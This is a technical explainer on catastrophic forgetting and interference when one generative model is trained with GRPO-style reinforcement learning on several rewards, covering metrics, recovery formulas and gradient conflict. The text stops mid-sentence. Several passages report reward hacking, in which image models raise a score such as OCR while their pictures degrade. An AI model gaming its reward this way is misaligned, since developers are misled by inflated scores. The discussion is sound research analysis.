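# Catastrophic forgetting and optimisation interference when one generative model is trained on several reward tasks

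## How one generative model is trained on several rewards

A generative model, such as a language model or an image generator, produces an output from a prompt. Developers first train it on a large body of existing text or images. Many then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. One reward rarely captures everything people want from a model, so developers use several. This can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses an ability it already had, and optimisation interference, in which training on one task harms performance on another.

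An image model can be trained to spell the words on a sign correctly, put the requested objects in the requested places, and make pictures that people like. Researchers have studied this combination mostly with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator with public weights, using one automatic score for each goal.

### Three rewards for an image model

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests whether a picture contains the objects named in the prompt, in the right number, colours and positions. It uses an object detector to find the objects and a second model to classify their colours. The test has 553 short prompts, such as "a photo of a bench left of a bear", and a picture passes only if it matches everything in the prompt. The verdicts agreed with those of human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time.

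OCR accuracy measures how closely the lettering in a picture matches the text the prompt asked for. Optical character recognition software reads the picture, and the error rate is the number of character edits needed to correct the result divided by the length of the requested text. The score is one minus this error rate. Negative scores are set to zero.

PickScore predicts how much people would like an image, given its prompt. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) trained it on more than 500,000 choices that users of a web app made between two images. It picked the user's favourite in 70.5% of held-out choices, compared with 68.0% for human experts. PickScore sometimes rates a better-looking image above one that is more faithful to the prompt, so its scores can conflict with GenEval's.

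These scores depend on how the model samples its pictures, above all on classifier-free guidance, which pushes each step of the drawing process away from what the model would draw with no prompt. *DiffusionOPD* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, before reward training, at 0.24 on GenEval and 0.12 on OCR without guidance, and at 0.63 and 0.59 with it. Much of a large gain over "the base model" may therefore come from measuring the base without guidance. GenEval scores are also close to their ceiling. In tests of *EPIC* (2026), a method for steering image generators at the time of use, GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that the GenEval evaluator had failed and judged 190 of them correct. Differences of a point or two near the top of the scale may be noise in the evaluator.

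### One update

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*. It sets the probability of each possible next choice, given the prompt and what it has produced so far. A *rollout* is one complete output, together with the choices that led to it. The *advantage* of a rollout is how much better it scored than a baseline.

Most of the work on image models, and much of the work on language models, uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close relative. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and applied it to mathematical reasoning in a language model. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the baseline. GRPO instead uses the average score of several rollouts for the same prompt as the baseline. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that this saves memory but requires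 many more rollouts per prompt, because a rollout's advantage is measured only against the other rollouts for that prompt.

One update runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and keep a fixed copy of the current model, the "old policy".
2. For each prompt, let the old policy generate a group of $G$ rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
3. Score every finished rollout, which gives rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$.
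4. Turn the rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:
$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$
5. Change the model's parameters so that choices made in rollouts with positive advantage become more likely, and choices made in rollouts with negative advantage less likely. Then return to step 1 with the changed model.

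In a made-up example, a prompt asks for a sign that says "LIGHTHOUSE", and the model generates four pictures with 0, 2, 2 and 4 of the ten letters wrong. Their OCR rewards are 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and their advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training reinforces the first picture, discourages the last, and ignores the middle two, although both got most of the letters right. If the pictures had 0, 1, 1 and 2 wrong letters instead, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. When a scorer gives similar pictures nearly equal scores, tiny and possibly meaningless differences therefore drive full-sized updates, which *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls an "illusory advantage".

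Implementations differ in which standard deviation they divide by. The public code for the best-known image version uses that of the whole batch, not the prompt's own group, as Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) note in *CANDOR*. This matters little with one reward, but when a batch holds several tasks, it scales all of them by the same standard deviation.

Step 5 has two safeguards, both built into the objective that training maximises. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a choice under the current model divided by its probability under the old policy. The objective, averaged over all choices in all rollouts, is
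$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$
The first term gives no further gain once the probability of a good choice has risen to $1+\varepsilon$ times its old value, or that of a bad choice has fallen to $1-\varepsilon$ times its old value, which limits how far a single batch moves the model. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises distance between the model $\pi_\theta$ and a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

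In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval prompts with and without the penalty, and both versions scored 0.95 on GenEval. On a general set of prompts, the model's score on DeQA, a measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty but only to 4.01 with it. Training on even one reward can therefore damage an ability that the reward does not measure.

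### Tokens and denoising steps

In a language model, each choice is a token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model already computes a probability for every possible next token, so $\rho$ is easy to calculate. Each reply gets only one reward, given when it is complete, even if it is two thousand tokens long. The basic version of GRPO gives every token in the reply the same advantage, so a correct answer reinforces all the reasoning that led to it, including any false steps.

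Flow-matching image generators posed a harder problem. Such a model learns from mixtures of a real image $x_0$ and pure noise $x_1$, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, where the time $t$ sets the proportions. It predicts the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which is the direction from image to noise. To generate an image, a sampler starts from noise at $t = 1$ and moves backwards along the predicted velocity in small steps until $t = 0$. Only the starting noise is random, so there are no alternatives to compare at a given step, and computing the ratio $\rho$ requires a great deal of computation.

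Liu and colleagues got round this by adding fresh noise at each step and correcting the velocity so that, at every time $t$, the distribution of partly denoised images is the same as under the original sampler. One step becomes
$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;\epsilon$$
where $v_\theta$ is the predicted velocity, $\Delta t$ is negative because sampling runs backwards in time, $\sigma_t$ sets the amount of noise and $\epsilon$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. Given $x_t$, only the last term is random, so the next state is a draw from a Gaussian whose mean depends on the model and whose variance does not. Each denoising step now plays the role of a token in a language model, and its probability density has a simple formula.

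Moving the centre of a Gaussian towards a sample makes that sample more likely. Training therefore shifts the predicted centre at each sampling step towards the sampled point if the final picture was better than the pictures it is compared with, and away from that point if it was worse. The KL penalty simplifies to a weighted squared difference between the velocities that the two models predict.

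Liu and colleagues generated 24 pictures per prompt, using 10 denoising steps in training and 40 in testing. Pictures made in 10 steps look worse, but they are adequate for training because GRPO only uses how the pictures in a group compare with each other. The shorter process made training more than four times as fast. With too little noise, the model explored hardly any alternatives and learned slowly, while too much noise made the pictures break down and the reward fall to zero. With these settings, separate copies of the model improved from 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval and from 0.59 to 0.92 on OCR accuracy, and another copy raised its PickScore from 21.72 to 23.31.

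*DanceGRPO* (2025) brought GRPO to image and video generators in the same month. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes GRPO's later spread to speech and 3D objects. It lists two difficulties that visual models share. The reward arrives only at the last step, and the models are particularly prone to reward hacking, where the score rises while the pictures get worse.

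### Several scores for one output, or several tasks

Papers use "multi-reward" and "multi-task" for two situations that behave differently.

Several rewards may score the same output. For example, a tool-using language model may earn one point for a well-formed reply and another for a correct one. The simplest approach adds the rewards and applies GRPO to the sum. A well-formed but wrong reply then gets the same advantage as a correct but badly formed one, so the advantage doesn't distinguish between the two faults. *GDPO* (2026) reduces this loss of information by normalising each reward within the group before adding them.

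In the other situation, the model is trained on several *reward tasks*, each consisting of a set of prompts and the reward that scores the outputs for them. The sign prompts go with the OCR reward and the object prompts with GenEval, so no picture has to satisfy both. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes each sample in such a run as keeping its own domain's reward and advantage. The tasks affect each other only through the model's parameters, where their updates add up.

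When two rewards score the same image, they may conflict, as when a more stylised image is less accurate, and then no training method can maximise both. Separate tasks need not involve this trade-off, since a model with enough capacity could in principle treat a sign prompt one way and an object prompt another. A drop in reward on one of these tasks therefore suggests a problem with the training or a limit of the network.

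Experiments often combine several rewards on one image with separate tasks that have their own prompts and rewards. Li and colleagues gave their aesthetics task an equal mix of three scores for the same image: PickScore, a second model of human preference, and a measure of how well the image matches the prompt. Their GenEval and OCR tasks had their own prompts and rewards. In *Flow-OPD*, Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) add GenEval, OCR, PickScore and DeQA to the training one after another, and present the result as a test of "mixing multiple datasets and rewards". Because this design combines several tasks and adds them in a fixed order, it is hard to trace a drop in performance to one cause.

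### Four ways to train

*Joint training*, or Mix-RL, is a single reinforcement learning run that draws on all reward tasks throughout. Some developers put prompts from every task into each batch, while Li and colleagues alternated between the tasks' datasets. All tasks usually share one algorithm and one group of settings, but developers have to decide how many prompts each task gets. They face the same choice even within GenEval. Liu and colleagues gave 15 of every 17 training prompts to positions, counting and two-colour prompts, where the starting model was weakest, and none to single objects, where it was nearly perfect.

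*Sequential training*, or cascade RL, trains the model on one task at a time, starting each stage from the model the previous stage produced. Each stage can use its own algorithm, but the developer must choose an order for the tasks, and the rewards in later stages do not measure performance on earlier tasks.

In *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, developers first train a specialist for each task, starting from a copy of the same model and using only that task's prompts and reward. The training algorithm can differ between specialists. For example, Li and colleagues used one algorithm for OCR and aesthetics and another for GenEval, where it learned faster. The specialists then become fixed teachers for one student, usually another copy of the starting model. The student generates an output for a prompt, the teacher for that prompt's task computes its own prediction at each of the student's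 tokens or denoising steps, and training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. According to *MOPD-Router* (2026), the developers of the large language models MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 have used this method.

*Weight merging* combines the same specialists without further training. It subtracts the starting model's parameters from each specialist's, then adds the differences, or a weighted average of them, back to the starting model. The only choice is how to weight the differences. Merging can also come before further training, as in Fang and colleagues' work, where a merged model is one of two starting points for the student.

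For $N$ reward tasks, the four ways compare as follows.

| Way to train | Training runs | Can runs go in parallel? | Signal that the combined model learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1 | No, there is only one | One score per finished output |
| Sequential training | $N$ | No, each stage needs the last one's model | One score per finished output |
| Specialists, then distillation | $N$ + 1 | Yes for the specialists; distillation comes after | A teacher's prediction at every token or denoising step |
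| Specialists, then weight merging | $N$ | Yes | None: arithmetic on the specialists' parameters |

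## What counts as forgetting and what counts as interference

Studies that compare these ways of training often attribute low scores to "catastrophic forgetting" or "interference", but researchers do not agree on what these terms mean. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on one set of addition facts and then on a second set. Training on the second set made the network lose most of its ability to answer the first. McCloskey and Cohen called this "catastrophic interference", but most researchers now call it catastrophic forgetting.

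In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a remedy, elastic weight consolidation, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. If training on task A ends with the parameters $\theta^*_A$, training on task B then minimises
$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$
where $L_B$ is the loss on task B, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_i$ estimates how much the model's predictions on task A depend on parameter $i$. The penalty keeps parameters that matter for task A near their earlier values and leaves the others free to learn task B. With this penalty, one network learned a series of image-classification tasks, and another a series of Atari games, with much less forgetting than under ordinary training.

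*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) gives the usual definition in this tradition, in which forgetting is a loss of performance on earlier tasks when new ones enter training, and backward transfer is an improvement on those earlier tasks. Work on reinforcement learning uses terms more loosely. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) uses "mode interference" for losses under sequential training, and Fang and colleagues describe falling scores in joint training as catastrophic forgetting.

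Forgetting is a drop in a model's performance on a task from a level it reached earlier in training. Interference is a gap in performance on one of two tasks between a model trained on both and a model trained on that task alone, with the same amount of data for it. One training run is therefore enough to establish forgetting, but establishing interference takes at least two.

### A table of scores

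A table of scores, with a row for each moment in training and a column for each task, makes the definitions exact. In the invented example below, developers train an image model on text rendering, then layout, then style. After each stage they test it on all three tasks, scoring each from 0 to 100.

| Moment | Text | Layout | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| After the text stage | 90 | 64 | 69 |
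| After the layout stage | 84 | 88 | 67 |
| After the style stage | 80 | 82 | 74 |

Let $S_{t,j}$ be the score on task $j$ at moment $t$. Forgetting on task $j$ at moment $T$ is the best score so far minus the current one:
$$F_j(T) = \max_{t \le T} S_{t,j} - S_{T,j}$$
At the end of training, forgetting is 90 − 80 = 10 points on text and 88 − 82 = 6 points on layout. It is zero on style, because the highest style score is in the last row. The average is 5.3 points over all three tasks but 8 points over the two tasks that were followed by another training stage, so a study needs to state which average it uses.

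A drop below the starting score also counts as forgetting. After the layout stage, the style score was 67, three points below its starting level, and the style stage later made up the loss. A model can therefore forget what it learned before reinforcement learning began and then regain it.

Transfer is the change in one task's score caused by training on another. The text stage raised the layout score from 60 to 64, a positive transfer of 4 points, and lowered the style score by 1 point. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of combining specialist language models and measures transfer to untrained tasks as the average change from the starting model across benchmarks outside the training domains.

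Averages like this can hide a large drop on one benchmark. If nine benchmarks rise by 3% and a tenth falls by 27%, the average change is zero. *CFA* (2026), which proposes a method against forgetting, instead reports the average change over the $k$ benchmarks with the worst changes, for every $k$ from one to all of them. In the example, this curve starts at −27%, is −12% for the worst two benchmarks, and reaches zero only when all ten are included. A broad score also hid a large drop in *ReSI-Math* (2026), which trained a model on single mathematics problems. Retraining on one problem raised the model's success on it from 11 of 16 attempts to 16 of 16. On a family of problems that the model had already mastered, success fell from 64 of 64 to 23 of 64, while the score on a broader development set fell only from 78.1 to 75.0.

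### Finding the true peak

The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose a model never changes, and developers test it at ten checkpoints, each time with a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3 points above the true level on average. If developers measure forgetting as the drop from the highest score, the model will seem to have forgotten about 3 points. This error grows with the number of checkpoints.

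Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, correct for this by sampling 160 answers to each prompt at each checkpoint and splitting them in half. They use one half to select the best checkpoint and the other to score it. They then swap the halves, average the two results, and repeat the process with 100 random splits. The estimate tends to understate forgetting, so a clearly positive value is good evidence that the model lost something.

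The same bias can enter when developers choose which model to keep. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) trains a language model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn. After each stage, it keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score on that domain and continues training from it. This common practice leaves the measure of forgetting unbiased only if the peak score is measured on a separate test set.

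Shen and colleagues also show that a model can forget while training on a single task. They trained their models on one fixed set of prompts and computed the peak and current success rates for each test prompt. Qwen3-8B-Base, a language model with 8 billion parameters, improved from 23.7% to 34.4% on competition mathematics, a net gain of 10.7 points. On average, success on a prompt rose 28.2 points from its starting level to its peak, then fell 17.5 points by the end, so the model lost more than half of what it had gained.

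They trace this to changes in the data that the model produces for itself. When a reward is simply right or wrong, a group of rollouts that are all correct has zero advantage, so a prompt that the model has mastered drops out of training until the model starts to fail on it again. To test this, they collected successful outputs from reinforcement learning runs and trained fresh copies of the starting model to imitate them, once in the original order and once shuffled, with the same data and settings. For a small Llama model on coding, performance fell from its peak by 12.4 points by the end of training with the original order and by 4.3 points with the shuffled one. The order of the data was therefore enough to cause most of the forgetting in that case. So when a model gets worse at task A during training on task B, the contents of task B may not be the whole reason.

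### Recovery

Recovery measures how much of the specialists' gains a combined model achieves. Let $s_j$ be the combined model's score on task $j$, $s_j^{0}$ the starting model's score and $s_j^{*}$ the score of the specialist for that task. The *headroom*, $s_j^{*} - s_j^{0}$, is the most that the combined model could be expected to gain. Two formulas are in use. Ma and colleagues average the recovery over the $M$ tasks:
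$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{s_j - s_j^{0}}{s_j^{*} - s_j^{0}}$$
Xie and colleagues divide the sum of the combined model's gains by the sum of the specialists' gains:
$$R_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\sum_j (s_j - s_j^{0})}{\sum_j (s_j^{*} - s_j^{0})}$$
Both formulas give 0 for the starting model and 1 for a model that equals every specialist, but they can rank two methods differently. The table below adds specialists and an invented joint run to the earlier example.

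| Model | Text | Layout | Style | Mean over tasks | Ratio of sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 60 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist for each task | 90 | 90 | 75 | 1 | 1 |
| Sequential run | 80 | 82 | 74 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Joint run | 86 | 84 | 72 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The sequential run scores higher on the mean, and the joint run scores higher on the ratio. The joint run is 6 points better on text and 2 points better on layout, while the sequential run is 2 points better on style. Style has only 5 points of headroom, so those 2 points add 0.40 to its recovery, whereas the 6 points on text add 0.15.

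Small headroom inflates noise in the same way. If the sequential run had scored 73 on style instead of 74, its mean recovery would have been 0.69, and the joint run would have scored higher under both formulas. A one-point error on text moves the mean by less than 0.01. Under the ratio, a one-point error on any task moves the result by 0.013, because the headrooms sum to 75.

The ratio has the opposite weakness because it weights each task in proportion to its headroom, so style counts for 7% of the total. If the joint run had ended at 65 on style, five points below the starting model, the ratio would still have been 0.73. The scores for the separate tasks are therefore needed with either formula.

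In Ma and colleagues' experiments, the headroom in mathematics was about 9 points, so an error of one point changes the recovery on mathematics by 0.11. They reduced this noise by sampling every mathematics question 32 times, but they ran each of the 500 software engineering problems only once, which can give a standard error of up to about 2.2 points. The headroom in software engineering was 15.4 points, so an error of that size would shift the mean recovery over their three domains by nearly 0.05, about as large as distillation's lead of 0.055 over joint training.

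The formulas also weight domains differently. Ma and colleagues average the benchmarks within a domain before they compute recovery, so every domain has the same weight. Xie and colleagues sum over benchmarks, so a domain with more benchmarks counts for more. Their target for each benchmark is the highest score that any specialist reached on it, even if that specialist trained on another domain.

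### The same amount of data

Interference on task $j$ is the difference in score between a run trained on that task alone and a run trained on it together with the other tasks, where both runs use the same number $n_j$ of training samples from task $j$:
$$I_j = S_j^{\text{alone}}(n_j) - S_j^{\text{together}}(n_j)$$
It is positive when the other tasks lowered the score on task $j$ and negative when they raised it.

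The condition on $n_j$ matters because a joint run divides its steps among the tasks. Suppose that three tasks have no influence on one another, as if each had a separate network inside the model, and that each task's specialist needs 1,000 steps. By step 1,000, a joint run that divides its steps equally has trained on each task for only about 333 steps, so all three scores trail the specialists'. The joint run catches up at step 3,000. In general, a joint run on $M$ such tasks needs about $M$ times as many steps as a run on one of them.

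If the tasks differ in difficulty, the total number of steps also depends on how they are divided. Three tasks that need 500, 500 and 2,000 steps would take 3,000 steps together if the steps were divided in proportion to need, and 6,000 if they were divided equally. Putting all the tasks into every batch does not avoid the extra steps, since each task then supplies only a third of the samples for each update. The factor $M$ is approximate, because some optimisers partly compensate for weaker gradients and a specialist's batch may have been larger than necessary.

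A joint run that learns more slowly per step is therefore no evidence of interference. Li and colleagues found that their joint runs converged more slowly than the specialists and took this as a sign of severe interference. Their specialists had trained for 47 hours on GenEval, 33 on OCR and 86 on aesthetics, a total of 166 hours. The two joint runs took 128 and 130 hours, or about 43 hours per task if the tasks shared the time equally. Without interference, such a run would be expected to finish OCR, nearly finish GenEval and get about halfway on aesthetics. The scores roughly follow this pattern, since both joint runs matched the OCR specialist and fell short on aesthetics. Hours are only a rough substitute for samples, and there may also have been some interference, but splitting the budget would have slowed the curves even without it.

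Ma and colleagues provide the better control by plotting the score in each domain against the number of samples from that domain. Their joint run used 150,000 to 180,000 samples per domain, about as many as the specialists, but recovered only 0.88 of the specialists' gains. Budget splitting cannot explain the remaining gap, though the joint run's different learning rate and batch size might. *ReSI-Math* matches the total budget instead, giving its sequential run and a conventional full-batch run 33,600 rollouts each. This comparison shows which schedule makes better use of a fixed amount of computation, but it does not isolate interference.

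### Three other causes of a low score

Conflicting rewards for the same output are one such cause. Suppose the best pictures a model can make for a prompt score 90 on faithfulness and 40 on beauty, 70 on both, or 40 and 90. A joint run that ends at 70 on both can't improve one score without lowering the other, even though each specialist beats it by 20 points on its own reward. Changing the weights of the two rewards only moves the model from one of these points to another.

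Over-optimisation, or reward hacking, can happen with a single reward. When Li and colleagues trained an image generator on OCR with DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method, the model reached high OCR scores but its pictures became much worse. So if a joint run that includes OCR loses image quality, the other tasks may not be the cause. In that case the loss is still forgetting, because the starting model made better pictures, but it is not interference between the training tasks.

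A model can also have too few parameters for all the tasks. Fang and colleagues and Li and colleagues froze the image generator's weights and trained an adapter, a small set of added parameters. Three specialists have three adapters in total, while a joint model has one of the same size, so the joint model could do worse even with perfect training. In Li and colleagues' setting, a shortage of parameters is an unlikely explanation because their distilled student nearly matched all three specialists with a single adapter of that size. The same result shows that the three tasks did not force a large trade-off. Xie and colleagues found that weight merging works less well in smaller models, which is consistent with a capacity limit but concerns only merging.

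The table below lists the comparison that each claim needs.

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| Later training lowered task A | The same model's score on task A just before and just after that training, with enough test samples to exclude noise |
| Task B in particular lowered task A | A second copy that continues on task A for the same number of steps |
| Joint training interferes with task A | A specialist with the same number of samples from task A, with settings tuned separately for each run |
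| The rewards themselves conflict | Runs with different weights on the rewards, and a search for any model of the same size that scores high on all of them |
| One reward was over-optimised | A run on that reward alone, with a quality test that was not part of the training |
| The model is too small | The same tasks and samples per task with a larger model or adapter |

Separate tuning matters because a badly chosen learning rate can make a method look weaker than it is. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, changing only the learning rate moved the validation score of a model trained on specialists' answers by up to 11.3 percentage points.

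### Applying the definitions

Fang and colleagues report that the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium rose from 0.63 to 0.94 with GenEval as the only reward. The score was 0.89 when they added OCR, 0.82 when they also added PickScore, and 0.73 when they also added DeQA, which measures image quality. They call this decline catastrophic forgetting. However, the scores with all four rewards equal those of their joint baseline, which suggests that the four results come from separate runs with different mixtures of rewards. If so, the decline is not forgetting, because no single model reached 0.94 and then lost it.

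The decline in GenEval could come from interference or from a smaller share of the training data. In the joint baseline, three of every five epochs went to GenEval, and one each to OCR and PickScore. If the runs were equally long, each added task left fewer steps for GenEval. DeQA had no prompts of its own. Its score was added to the rewards for images from the other tasks, so the final drop from 0.82 to 0.73 may reflect a real trade-off between rewards. Training a GenEval specialist for three fifths as long would show how much of the decline comes from the smaller share of data.

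Too little training on a task does not easily explain a fall below the starting score, because it would leave the score near where it began. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with 30 billion parameters, jointly on mathematics, code, instruction following and chat. Its score on a coding benchmark fell from 0.331 to 0.260, although a quarter of the training examples were code. Either training on the other tasks did harm, or the reward for code led the model away from what the benchmark measures. Training the same model only on code would distinguish the two, but their comparison of separate and joint training uses a smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

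A specialist can also lose an ability that its reinforcement learning did not target. Fang and colleagues' PickScore specialist scored 0.51 on GenEval, down from 0.63 at the start. This drop is forgetting, because the model had the ability before reinforcement learning. It is also interference by the definition above. The specialist trained on no GenEval samples, so the GenEval-only model to compare it with is the starting model. Neither term identifies the cause, which may be over-optimisation of PickScore.

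The choice of starting score can determine whether a model appears to have gotten better or worse at a task. Li and colleagues' GenEval specialist scored 0.40 on OCR. The starting model scored 0.59 with classifier-free guidance and 0.12 without it, so the specialist's score is either a loss of 0.19 or a gain of 0.28. Fang and colleagues describe DiffusionNFT, the method used to train this specialist, as incompatible with guidance. The starting score without guidance is therefore probably the right one to compare with, and the specialist probably got better at text without training on it.

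Such losses can be large in language models that act as agents, but a lower score does not always mean that the model has lost knowledge. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to use tools by imitating successful examples from a larger one. The examples all used one format for tool calls. When the model had to write its calls in JSON instead, its success rate was 0.1%, down from 33.5% before training. The paper calls this interference and measures it against the initial model, which agrees with the definition above because the training included no JSON examples.

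In another test, the researchers trained the model on examples in other formats and then tested it in one it had not practised. Success fell from 44.6% to 8.5%. Adding practice in that format, on exercises that spelled out which steps to take, raised success to 58.8%. Without the training in other formats, the same practice gave 32.5%. The model had evidently learned something useful about the tasks from the other formats but could not express it in the unpractised one. When the researchers trained the model on a single format with GRPO instead of imitation, they saw no such collapse in the others.

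A small drop in score may be noise. Suppose the GenEval score falls from 0.95 to 0.93 during the last stage of a sequential run. If the test uses one picture for each of its 553 prompts, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a drop of two points could easily be chance. With four pictures per prompt, the standard error is about half as large, so the drop is probably real and counts as forgetting, however small it is.

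The gap between a sequential run and a specialist has two parts:
$$s_j^{*} - s_j = \big(s_j^{*} - \text{peak}_j\big) + \big(\text{peak}_j - s_j\big)$$
The first part is what the run never learned, and the second is what it forgot. In the invented example, the sequential run ended 8 points below the layout specialist because it never learned 2 of those points and forgot the other 6. In practice the score from before the last stage may be missing, which makes the two parts hard to separate. Li and colleagues give only the final scores of their sequential run, 0.94 on GenEval and 0.91 on OCR, each two points below the specialist. They attribute the run's limited performance partly to catastrophic forgetting, but the two points could belong to either part. Ma and colleagues tested their sequential run throughout and saw mathematics accuracy fall while the model trained on software engineering.

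## When the gradients of two tasks conflict

A jointly trained model can do worse on a task than a model trained only on that task, and later stages of sequential training can undo some of the gains from earlier stages. Researchers often attribute both problems to conflicts between the tasks' gradients. A task's gradient is a vector with one entry per parameter. It points in the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the task's average reward fastest, and its length is the rate of that increase.

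1. All tasks share one set of parameters, so an update for one task also changes how the model behaves on the others.
2. The change in another task's reward is roughly the inner product of that task's gradient and the update.
3. This inner product is often negative.
4. Joint training is therefore slow, and the model loses abilities.

The tasks share parameters, and the inner product formula follows from standard calculus when updates are small. The open questions are how often the inner product is negative and whether a negative value is enough to cause the losses.

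### How one task's update changes another task's reward

Let $J_k$ be the average reward on task $k$ and $g_k$ its gradient. If training changes the parameters by a small amount $\Delta\theta$, the reward changes by
$$\Delta J_k \approx \langle g_k, \Delta\theta \rangle$$
The inner product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. Dividing it by the product of the vectors' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

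*Flow-OPD* applies this formula to an image generator that trains on task 1 only:
$$\Delta J_k \approx \langle \nabla_\theta J_k, \Delta\theta\rangle \propto \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A_1(x)\,\langle \nabla_\theta J_k,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x|c)\rangle\big]$$
Here $x$ is a picture that the model generated for prompt $c$, and $A_1(x)$ is its advantage on task 1. Each picture contributes its advantage multiplied by the effect that making it more likely would have on task $k$. Task $k$ has no reward in this run, so when $\langle \nabla_\theta J_k, \Delta\theta\rangle$ is negative, its score falls and nothing in training opposes the drop.

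In joint training, the update also contains each task's own gradient. If the update is the sum of two tasks' gradients, applied with learning rate $\eta$, task 1's objective changes by
$$\Delta J_1 \approx \eta\,\big(\|g_1\|^2 + \langle g_1, g_2\rangle\big)$$
The first term is the progress task 1 would make alone, and the second is the effect of task 2. A negative second term slows task 1's progress, but task 1 gets worse only if that term is larger in magnitude than the first.

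Fang and colleagues extend the single-reward argument to joint training without making this distinction. They take the falling GenEval and OCR scores in their mixed-reward runs as confirmation that the gradients conflict, but they report no gradient measurements in the main text or the appendix. Each task's smaller share of the training steps could also explain the decline. Their joint run gave each epoch to one task, so every update followed a single task's gradient. They could have tested for conflict by computing the inner product of two tasks' gradients at a series of checkpoints.

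### An example with two parameters

Suppose a model has two parameters, and its two tasks have gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$. Both gradients have length 1, and their inner product is −0.5. An update for task 1 alone improves task 1 by 1 and worsens task 2 by 0.5, in units of the learning rate.

The sum of the gradients is $(0.5, 0.87)$, and its inner product with each gradient is about 0.5. Although the gradients conflict, the summed update improves both tasks, each at half the speed it would reach alone.

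If $g_2$ is three times as long, $(-1.5, 2.6)$, the sum becomes $(-0.5, 2.6)$, and each update makes task 1 worse by 0.5. Task 2 improves by 7.5, compared with 9 when trained alone. The angle between the gradients is the same as before, so the harm to task 1 comes from the difference in length.

In 2020, Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed a remedy called PCGrad in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. When two gradients have a negative inner product, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other:
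$$\tilde g_1 = g_1 - \frac{\langle g_1,g_2\rangle}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2, \qquad \tilde g_2 = g_2 - \frac{\langle g_1,g_2\rangle}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1$$
It then adds the results. If the inner product is zero or positive, PCGrad leaves both gradients unchanged. With more than two tasks, it compares each gradient with all the others in random order.

In the example, $\tilde g_1 = (0.75, 0.43)$ and $\tilde g_2 = (0, 2.6)$, so the update is $(0.75, 3.03)$. Task 1 now improves by 0.75, and task 2 improves slightly less than it did with the plain sum.

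| Length of $g_2$ | Update | Change on task 1 | Change on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain sum | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 3 | Plain sum | −0.50 | +7.50 |
| 3 | Sum after PCGrad | +0.75 | +6.75 |

By the same calculation, the plain sum harms task 1 only if $g_2$ is more than $1/|\cos|$ times as long as $g_1$, where $\cos$ is the cosine between them, which is negative. $g_2$ must be more than twice as long at a cosine of −0.5, more than 10 times as long at −0.1, and more than 1,000 times as long at −0.001. Showing that conflict makes a jointly trained model worse on a task therefore requires both the cosine and the two lengths.

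### Forgetting without a conflict

The inner product is a poor guide to how an update will affect an ability that the model has already learned as well as it can, because the gradient $g_k$ is zero at the peak of $J_k$, and so is its inner product with any update. The change in reward then depends on the second-order term in the approximation:
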